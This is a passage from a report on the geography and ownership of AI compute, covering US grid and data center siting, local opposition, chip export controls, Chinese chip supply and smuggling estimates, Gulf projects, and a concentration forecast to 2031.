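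curtailment rate = [sum over all hours of max(0, demand + L − P)] / (8,760 × L)

where P is the seasonal peak that planners are already prepared to serve, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

Suppose demand on a grid peaks at 100 GW and exceeds 95 GW for 40 hours a year, averaging 97 GW in those hours. A new 5 GW load running constantly would push demand in those hours above the old peak by an average of 2 GW. To avoid this, it would have to give up 80 of the 43,800 gigawatt-hours it would otherwise use in a year, a curtailment rate of 0.18 percent.

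For the real grid, the study found room for 76 GW at a rate of 0.25 percent, 98 GW at 0.5 percent and 126 GW at 1 percent. The lowest rate equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, but most cuts would be partial, and the average cut would last 1.7 hours. If the servers for one gigawatt cost $15 billion and are written off over five years, 22 idle hours would cost about $7.5 million. A year idle while waiting for a connection would cost $3 billion.

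In theory, 76 GW would be enough for every large data center in the US pipeline. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) puts that pipeline at around 45 GW of IT capacity, or about 60 GW with cooling and losses.

But the calculation leaves out transmission limits and the time power plants need to start up or change output. A grid operator has to serve a load at a particular substation and can't use spare capacity elsewhere if the connecting line is full. It also has to be sure the data center will cut back when asked. In PJM, the study found room for about 24 GW even at a 1 percent rate, while PJM's 2025 forecast had data centers adding about 30 GW to peak load by 2030. Norris and colleagues warn against concluding that the country can do without new power plants and lines.

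The rules for flexible loads are still unsettled. PJM wanted to curtail large loads that don't have matching new generation, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan in October 2026, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A month later, PJM proposed studying new loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC has approved a voluntary option in SPP, the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, where large loads can choose "non-firm" service that the operator can interrupt.

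### Toward Texas and the Midwest

Texas and the Midwest had 33 percent of operating US hyperscale capacity at the end of 2025 and account for 53 percent of the new capacity in the pipeline, according to Synergy Research Group. The 53 percent is a share of future additions by the 21 companies Synergy tracks, not of all US data centers or AI compute. Lightwave's *U.S. hyperscalers shift market build-out targets to the Midwest and Texas* wrongly dates the 53 percent to the end of 2025. If the US pipeline is about as large as existing capacity, the two regions will have 43 percent of the total once companies build everything in the pipeline.

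Synergy forecasts that Northern Virginia will still have the largest single concentration. Not all the growth is going inland, either. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that Atlanta passed Northern Virginia in data center construction in the first half of 2026.

Developers mostly look for sites that can get electricity soon, a criterion known as speed to power. Texas has an advantage because its main grid lies entirely within the state and is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction, so state officials can change the connection rules themselves. A 2025 Texas law requires customers adding loads of 75 MW or more to pay study fees and accept disconnection in emergencies. Texas also has abundant gas and land.

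Gas matters because new gas plants can get through the queue sooner than other generation. Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* (2026) found that projects in the parts of PJM and Texas where data centers are growing had waited three to four years, and that gas projects moved significantly faster. S&P Global (2026) reports that proposed US gas capacity rose nearly 68 percent in a year, after rising 159 percent the year before.

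Texas also had 439 GW of requests to connect large loads to its grid in May 2026, about 87 percent of them from data centers, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of the grid operator's slides. Only 3.9 GW of these large loads were operating in March. The requests are about five times the state's record peak demand and far more than Synergy's national pipeline, so most of them must be speculative or duplicates.

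States are trying to discourage such requests with special tariffs. According to EPRI, these typically require contracts of 10 to 15 years, deposits, exit fees and payment for power whether or not the customer uses it. State regulators approved 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, including one for data centers served by AEP Ohio.

### Leaving the grid

Some developers generate their own power to avoid waiting for the grid. xAI used gas generators at its first Memphis site until the grid could supply more. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe is working with Microsoft on two new buildings and an on-site power plant, according to Lightwave.

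An off-grid site that runs on gas still depends on a pipeline. A gigawatt of gas generation burns roughly 150 to 220 million cubic feet a day, depending on its efficiency, so on-site gas favors regions with large pipelines. The site also needs spare turbines because it has no grid to fall back on. On-site gas can make individual sites bigger, since a developer with enough gas can build a gigawatt site where the local grid can offer only 300 MW.

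Most nuclear deals for data centers involve existing reactors and the ordinary grid. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, which its owner plans to restart in 2027. Amazon bought a campus beside the state's Susquehanna nuclear plant and planned to take power directly from it. After FERC refused in November 2024 to let the campus draw more power that way, Amazon and the plant's owner agreed to deliver the power through the grid instead. Most proposals to power campuses with small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, are for the 2030s.

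Data centers in orbit are much further off. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, while Colossus 2 has the capacity of almost 1.5 million H100s. Google plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027, and SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million computing satellites.

Orbit offers nearly constant sunlight and no neighbors to object, but the solar panels and radiators would be enormous. Sunlight there delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, so panels with 30 percent efficiency would need to cover 3 square kilometers to match the IT power of Colossus 2. With no air or water to carry heat away, the satellites would have to radiate it. A good two-sided radiator at 27 degrees Celsius sheds about 830 watts per square meter, so the satellites would also need 1.5 square kilometers of radiators, and more if the radiators absorb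 sunlight.

### Refusals, bans and lawsuits

Several groups count projects stopped by local opposition, but they use different definitions. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports Heatmap Pro's count of cancellations. Data Center Watch, run by the company 10a Labs, also counts delays. Its figures appear in Fortune (2026), its own *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a count by Relae.

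| Period | What the count includes | Projects | Size or value | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | canceled | 25 | 4.7 GW | Gizmodo |
| 2025 | blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion | Fortune |
| Q1 2026 | blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| Q2 2026 | blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| Q3 2026 | stopped | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |

Relae's count of 16 cancelled projects leaves out delays, so the drop from 45 doesn't mean that opposition faded. Its count more than doubled from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

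Voters have been even more hostile. On November 3, 2026, they favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Nine of the 40 were only advisory. Ohio, one of the states attracting large AI sites, had 21 of the contests (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), so opposition has followed the industry into the Midwest. Four Ohio towns banned data centers above 25 MW, which rules out any frontier site.

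Electricity prices are a large part of the dispute. PJM's auction price for guaranteed capacity rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for the following year. Its independent market monitor named data center growth as the main reason for tight supply and high prices. Fortune (2026) cites projections from studies that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade.

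New York went furthest in restricting new sites. In July 2026 its governor halted new data centers that need more than 50 MW (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). The pause lasts up to a year while the state writes new rules (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

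Courts have sometimes ruled for developers, sometimes ruled for local opponents, and sometimes pushed them to settle. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a planned complex of 37 data centers in Northern Virginia, because the county hadn't given proper public notice. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after a local vote against it. The developer had sued, and the township settled.

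### Delay or dispersal?

Delay is easier to demonstrate. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due in 2026 would be late or might never open. Opposition accounts for only part of this, since power constraints and equipment shortages also contributed. The delays could be worse when measured by capacity. Up to 11 of the 16 GW due that year showed no sign of construction in February, according to *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026), and building typically takes 12 to 18 months.

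The counts don't show whether developers took their blocked projects elsewhere. The best evidence that they sometimes do comes from Singapore, which paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to early 2022. Many developers went to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* lists Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam among markets that fell in the ranking because of local constraints, and Johor among those growing fast.

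The United States is so large that a developer refused at one site can usually find another within the country. A ban in one Ohio town leaves more than a thousand townships in the state to try. Statewide bans could instead concentrate compute in the states that still allow it. If ten states had equal shares of new building and five banned it, leaving the other five with equal shares, the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, would double from 0.1 to 0.2 for new sites.

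### More regions, but the same country and owners

Power supply has so far spread new capacity across more regions without making the largest sites smaller. The IT power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a site would reach 3 GW of IT power, or about 4 GW in total, around the start of 2028, sooner than EPRI expects a training run to need that much. Developers would have to split their largest runs across several sites only if the trend slowed or their runs grew faster than expected.

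The regional spread may not last. Texas has by far the largest pipeline of planned data centers in the US, so some of what Northern Virginia loses could concentrate there.

Power constraints and local opposition push little compute abroad. Even so, Synergy expects US data center capacity to double in three years and the country to keep well over half of the world's capacity for the next five. A national moratorium, which some leading House Democrats called for in November 2026, could change that. Plentiful power also isn't enough to attract frontier compute. China has the power but is short of advanced chips.

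Scarce power may favor the largest owners. A company needs a very strong balance sheet to sign a 15-year contract for a gigawatt, post the deposit and pay for a substation. Synergy counts 74 companies expanding in the United States, but seven hyperscale companies are driving much of the growth. When OpenAI decided against an expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took over the project.

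## How chip supply and government policy divide compute between countries

Most advanced AI chips go to the United States because the biggest buyers build their data centers there. US export controls block the sale of many advanced chips to China, which can't yet make nearly enough of its own. Since 2025 the US government has also licensed large shipments to partners such as the United Arab Emirates, on terms that leave American companies with much of the control over the chips.

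### From design to data center

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and so do Google and its partner Broadcom. TSMC makes most of the processors in Taiwan and packages them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), much of it from South Korea. Other companies then build the chips into servers for data centers.

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while processors stayed near 14 percent. A company with plenty of processors but too little memory can't finish its chips.

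Each country along this path can block the part that passes through it, but the United States has the widest reach. Its foreign direct product rule extends US law to chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government can stop a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia that never enters the United States. The importing country can also refuse chips, as China has.

Export licenses matter more for Nvidia, which sells to customers in many countries, than for Google, which installs many of its TPUs in its own data centers. Google's supply is large, with Broadcom shipping TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

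### How the export rules changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the controls to most of the world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule as governing who could import chips, how many, and where they could install them. Without a special exemption, most countries would have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

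US policy on chip exports to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the US began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Chinese buyers had already imported H20s with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports.

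In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the door to a much better chip, the H200. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny such applications, and now reviews them case by case. The limit depends on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100:

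1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

That is below the new limit of 21,000, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips are well above it. For each type of chip, shipments to China also can't exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. A US laboratory has to test samples before export, and buyers have to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Two later measures closed routes outside China. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies need a license wherever they are, a requirement that dates from 2023. The second measure was an interim final rule on renting computing power remotely, which had still been largely legal. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded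 that export rules didn't cover cloud computing.

A new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, to stop what BIS (2026) described as circumvention through data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a license if they know a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That limit equals about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, a tiny fraction of a frontier site. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

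The rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added license requirements for five countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The main requirements in December 2026 are as follows.

| Destination or use | US license for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Most of Europe, Japan | not required |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | required |
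| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | required, except for US-headquartered companies |
| China, H200 or weaker | required, case-by-case review |
| China, better than H200 | required, presumption of denial |
| Chinese-headquartered companies abroad | required, presumption of denial |
| Foreign data centers renting more than about 758 H100e to Chinese companies | required |

### Two governments have to agree

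The January rule led to few sales at first. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese buyers had licenses but deliveries were still negligible.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing approves H200 imports case by case and that most of each company's allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, must stay outside the mainland. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that US regulators require Chinese customers to use their H200s only inside China. If both accounts are right, Chinese companies can't legally use most of their allowance anywhere.

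Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If each chip sold for $27,000, that would be about 90,000 chips. The company then stopped these sales. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, as saying "we are no longer shipping" them. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

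### What Huawei can make

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is far less powerful. These are Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total H100e | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Huawei's output is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's, and Epoch puts the plausible maximum at 6 percent. Google's TPU shipments in one quarter were more than twice Huawei's output for the year.

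Even this output depends on foreign parts. Epoch estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese companies can probably supply. The remaining 510,000 depend on smuggled HBM or on a stockpile from before the US restricted HBM sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

To see how Huawei would do with Chinese HBM alone, Epoch splits the gap into two factors:

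Nvidia's lead in compute = lead in usable HBM × lead in compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia's output is about 200 times Huawei's, the product of a 73-fold lead in memory and a 2.7-fold lead in chip performance. By 2028, the memory lead would shrink to 11-fold as Chinese factories expand, but the performance lead would grow to 9-fold because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. Nvidia's output would then be about 100 times Huawei's.

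Huawei's estimated share from chips with Chinese HBM doubles from 0.5 percent in 2026 to 1 percent in 2028. The 4 percent estimate for 2026 is higher because it includes chips with every kind of memory. The 2028 estimate also leaves out chips with slower memory. If Huawei made as many of those in 2028 as in 2026, they would add about 375,000 H100e and bring its share to roughly 1.4 percent.

Export controls also keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. SMIC, the company that makes Huawei's processors, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be a large increase, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

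Huawei's figures leave out AI chips designed by other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, though these companies compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory. But H100e doesn't measure software, where Huawei is well behind Nvidia. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's own engineers couldn't complete a training run.

### Plenty of power, too few chips

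China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. Its "East Data, West Compute" plan, which began in 2022, directs data centers toward western regions with cheap land and power. According to Hanso (2025), the plan's target was 300 exaFLOP per second of national computing capacity in 2025. But that target counts 32-bit operations and includes ordinary computing, so it is a poor guide to how many frontier models China could train.

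Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is part of this western build-out. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to judge which buildings are running, and estimates that the site has 81,000 H100 equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. That is 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's current capacity. Epoch's published comparison gives 7 percent, which is about the share Horinger would reach after another building opens in late December, bringing it to 104,000 H100 equivalents.

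The difference in electricity is much smaller, because Horinger has almost 14 percent of Colossus 2's IT power. Horinger could hold about 200,000 H100e if its hardware were as efficient as Colossus 2's. Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin should have more than thirty times as many.

China has enough electricity to run inefficient chips. At Horinger's efficiency, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 2.5 GW, including cooling and losses, or roughly 0.2 percent of China's electricity if they ran all year. Moving data centers west may change which Chinese regions have compute, but it can't raise the national total much until China has more chips.

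### How many chips reach China illegally

Smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate from April 2026. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production, so smuggled chips made up about 35 percent of its total, with a range of 19 to 57 percent.

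Epoch made the estimate in two ways. One starts with public allegations about diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. In simplified form,

chips smuggled = chips alleged × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose half of the alleged chips reached China. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, Epoch's median guess, the total smuggled is 564,000 H100e. At a detection rate of 10 percent it is 1.4 million, and at 80 percent it is 176,000. Nobody knows the true rate, and Epoch bases its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

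Two cases account for about 90 percent of the chips alleged to have reached China. One is a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other rests on press reports that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Neither allegation has been proven in court, and any chips missing from Megaspeed's sites may not be in China.

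For the second method, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found inside China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through such sellers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 for the first method. Epoch's simulation averages the two, and the final range is narrower than either method's own. It is probably too narrow, because both methods depend partly on the same chips and the same news reports.

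Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025 builds on that work, and so does part of Epoch's model.

Trade records are a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap of more than $3 billion consistent with smuggling. At the prices in the Supermicro case, servers worth that much would provide about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of the median estimate.

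Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap isn't proof. An importing country usually records where goods were made, while an exporting country records where they are expected to go. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Some of the servers may also contain no AI chips.

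### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned 1 GW data center in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the site, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. The companies announced the project in May 2025 and planned at the time to open the first 200 MW in 2026. The site is part of a campus with a planned capacity of 5 GW.

Stargate UAE would hold about 900,000 H100e if the 1 GW includes cooling and losses and the hardware is as efficient as Abilene's. That is about as much compute as the largest American sites of late 2026, but far less than the largest ones planned for 2028.

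The Abu Dhabi data center project depends on US licenses for advanced chips. Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE also promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home.

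The first license for G42 itself was much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized it to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. That is roughly 85,000 H100 equivalents, about as much as Horinger has and less than half of what the first 200 MW could hold. To reach its planned size, the project needs more licenses or chips that American partners import under their own licenses.

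The UAE's existing government cloud is small. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists an Oracle system in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or about 10,000 H100 equivalents, which is less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. War in the region could slow Gulf projects by disrupting investment.

### Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Europe

Malaysia gained data centers when Singapore paused approvals. Under the new US rule, data centers in Malaysia need a license to keep renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Malaysian companies also need a license to import advanced chips, while American companies there only have to accept reporting by their suppliers. Malaysia will probably keep attracting data centers, but American companies may own more of them.

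Saudi Arabia is following the UAE's route. In November 2025, its state-backed AI company, Humain, received authorization for the same number of chips as G42, under similar conditions. That month it also announced a 500 MW data center with xAI.

European countries mostly don't need US licenses, so they are limited more by money, electricity and demand. Germany's JUPITER, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. If each chip provided 2.5 H100e, the five together would have 1.25 million H100e, less than Colossus 2 has now.

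### Why governments want compute at home

According to CNAS, governments pay for domestic compute to protect sensitive data, attract investment and jobs, build AI that suits local languages, and depend less on the United States or China. Its index covers 185 government-backed projects, 59 percent of which involve infrastructure. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed funding, although the totals mix early plans with actual spending.

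Many of these projects replace one kind of dependence with another. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. About 63 percent of all projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so at least half of all projects have an American partner. The share that relies on American companies is probably higher, because a project can buy American chips without listing the seller as a partner.

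South Korea's A.X K1 shows that a domestic program can train a large model from scratch and still be far from the frontier in compute. A group led by SK Telecom trained it with government support on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s. The model has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1/250 of the compute used for Grok 4.

Owning the hardware still gives a government some independence, because a foreign cloud provider can cut off a customer immediately. A country with its own chips can keep running them after new deliveries stop, for as long as they remain useful.

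### If the controls loosen or tighten

Loosening chip export controls on China would help Chinese developers a lot but leave the United States far ahead. The think tank CFR calculates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until at least 2028. Added to a world stock of 50 million H100 equivalents, those chips would raise China's share from about 10 to 15 percent and lower the US share from 72 to 68 percent. The Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, would fall slightly, to about the level it would have if two countries split the world's compute equally.

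The existing US rule wouldn't allow Nvidia to sell three million H200s to China. Nvidia would have to sell at least six million in the United States, but it sold only 4.5 million chips of all kinds worldwide in 2025. Removing the US limits would also do little by itself while China keeps restricting imports to support its own chipmakers.

Tighter rules on renting chips mostly change who uses them. A data center in Johor that loses its Chinese customers still has its hardware and can look for new customers, so Malaysia's share of compute might hardly change. Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment would do more to limit China's own supply, especially now that its stockpile of foreign HBM is running out. These controls would also give China more reason to replace foreign suppliers, and higher demand for smuggled chips could offset part of the effect.

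Export licensing matters more for US partners than for China. If the UAE received all 500,000 chips a year at 2.5 H100e each, it would get 1.25 million H100e, about 5 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output. A return to caps like those in the AI Diffusion Rule would block most of those chips. Current policy lets compute spread to such countries while favoring American owners and operators, so compute could become less concentrated by country with little change in who owns the chips.

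## A forecast of concentration to 2031

The United States will probably still hold about two-thirds of the world's AI compute at the end of 2031, and five companies will probably own a similar share. The largest site will be several times bigger than today's, but its share of the world total will probably be smaller. The forecast for 2028 is fairly firm because many of the big sites are already under construction, but the one for 2031 is much less certain.

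### Three steps

The forecast starts from today's shares, adds the sites developers are building now, and then adjusts for the forces that spread or concentrate compute:

forecast share = (1 − w) × today's share + w × share among sites under construction + adjustment

Here w is the share of the world's future compute that sites now under construction will hold. It is about 0.15 for the end of 2028. For 2031 it is close to zero, because developers haven't started building most of what will be running by then.

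Today's shares are a decent guide to shares over the next two years or so, provided they come from data that cover most of the market. The top twenty hyperscale markets lost only two percentage points of share between 2024 and 2026, and the five largest owners gained eight between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Shares from narrower data change much more. The accessible data for the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* cover only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. The US share in those data was 41, 35, 55, 57, 48 and 69 percent in July of each year from 2020 to 2025, an average change of more than 11 points a year. A few large clusters can cause swings like that when they open or become publicly known.

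The construction count is useful for forecasting two to three years ahead, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only if work has started and the site has a significant chance of completion. The adjustments are the weakest step because they rest on judgment, and the forecast depends mostly on them beyond 2028.

### Sites under construction

By the end of 2028, sixteen sites should each have at least a million H100e, according to Epoch's data as copied in September 2026 by the visualization group Globaia (2026). Only Stargate Abilene and Colossus 2 have passed that mark so far.

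| Site | Location | Owner of the chips | Million H100e | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | Oracle | 5.10 | Dec 2028 |
| Stargate Shackelford | Texas | Oracle | 4.56 | Nov 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Microsoft | 4.53 | May 2028 |
| Hyperion | Louisiana | Meta | 4.25 | Jan 2028 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Iowa | undisclosed | 3.67 | Nov 2027 |
| Google Fort Wayne | Indiana | Google | 2.94 | Jun 2028 |
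| Stargate Michigan | Michigan | Oracle | 2.88 | Dec 2028 |
| Stargate Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Oracle | 2.63 | Dec 2028 |
| Stargate Milam | Texas | SoftBank | 2.50 | Dec 2028 |
| Goodnight | Texas | Google (uncertain) | 2.28 | Oct 2027 |
| Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi | G42 (likely) | 2.02 | Jan 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceX | 1.82 | Feb 2027 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1.75 | Mar 2028 |
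| Crusoe Abilene Expansion | Texas | Microsoft | 1.71 | Nov 2027 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 1.03 | Jan 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 1.02 | open |

Ranking the sites by power instead of compute changes the order. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Fairwater Wisconsin first among planned sites, with 2,263 MW of IT power, and New Carlisle second, with 1,925 MW. New Carlisle is only thirteenth by compute. Most of the sites due in late 2027 and 2028 should get newer chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, that deliver more than twice as many H100e per megawatt as the hardware at Abilene.

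The total depends heavily on the date and on when Epoch AI made the estimate. The first row below comes from a table Epoch published in June 2026 and leaves out a test entry that duplicates Google's Omaha site. The other rows use the September data and count only buildings due to be running by each date.

| Date | Sites with about 1 million H100e or more | Total (million H100e) | Share outside the US |
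|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2028, June estimate | 10 | 18.9 | 11% |
| End of April 2028 | 11 | 24.0 | 8% |
| End of June 2028 | 12 | 29.9 | 7% |
| End of 2028 | 16 | 44.7 | 5% |

Stargate UAE is the only foreign site in every row. Its share falls because the American total grows around it.

Among the sixteen sites, Texas has 27 percent of the compute and Wisconsin 16 percent. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 78 percent, or 86 percent if one of them owns the chips at Cedar Rapids. Oracle alone owns 36 percent, all of it for OpenAI. With the SoftBank and G42 sites included, OpenAI is the named user of 46 percent of the compute, before counting any part of Fairwater Wisconsin. At the largest sites, use will therefore be more concentrated than ownership.

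The five largest sites at the end of 2028 will be slightly closer to each other in size than the five largest in late November 2026. The Herfindahl index for the top five falls from 0.215, equivalent to 4.6 equal sites, to 0.202, equivalent to 4.9. Both values are close to 0.2, the minimum for any group of five.

The definition of a site makes a bigger difference. Stargate Abilene and the Crusoe expansion share a street address but have different owners, and Stargate Shackelford is about 23 kilometers away. Together the three would have 7.3 million H100e, more than any single entry in the table. They are three sites in a simple count, but might be counted as one when assessing the risk from a storm or a regional power failure.

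### The size of the whole

A forecast of shares also needs a forecast of the world total. The world stock grew from about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to perhaps 50 million in late 2026, which implies sales of about 30 million in a year. If sales keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the rate Josh You gives in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, companies will buy 75 million H100e in 2027 and 188 million in 2028. That would bring the stock to about 310 million by the end of 2028. If sales grow only 1.8-fold a year, the stock will reach about 200 million.

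If the world's compute is 250 million H100e, the middle value, the sixteen sites would hold 18 percent of it. If every site opened six months late, their total would be the one now projected for June 2028, and their share would be 12 percent. The weight w is set at 0.15, the midpoint of these two shares. All the sites in the September data add up to 64 million H100e at the end of 2028, so even a perfect construction count would leave out most of the world's compute.

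### Projects that slip

Epoch AI's projections have held up fairly well, though delays have been more common than early openings. The table compares projections from June 2026 with the list Epoch published in late November.

| Site | June projection | Late November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by July | 1.475 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by November | 1.019 million |
| New Carlisle | 0.82 million by late June | 0.818 million |
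| Prometheus | 1.0 million by October | 0.770 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million by mid-November | below the top five |

Colossus 2 beat its projection and Abilene met its date. New Carlisle reached the expected size, but by September Epoch had revised its opening date from June to October. Prometheus was a quarter smaller than expected. Cedar Rapids wasn't among the five largest sites. It would have been in the top three if its first phase had opened on schedule, so it is either late or smaller than Epoch thought.

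Older projections were also fairly accurate. *AI data centers will need huge amounts of power* (2025), a repost of an Epoch announcement, projected that Colossus 2 would have the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, which is within about 5 percent of the latest estimate. It also projected that Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater would each have the equivalent of 5 million H100s by late 2027 or early 2028. Current projections are 10 to 15 percent lower, and Fairwater Wisconsin's expected completion has moved to May 2028.

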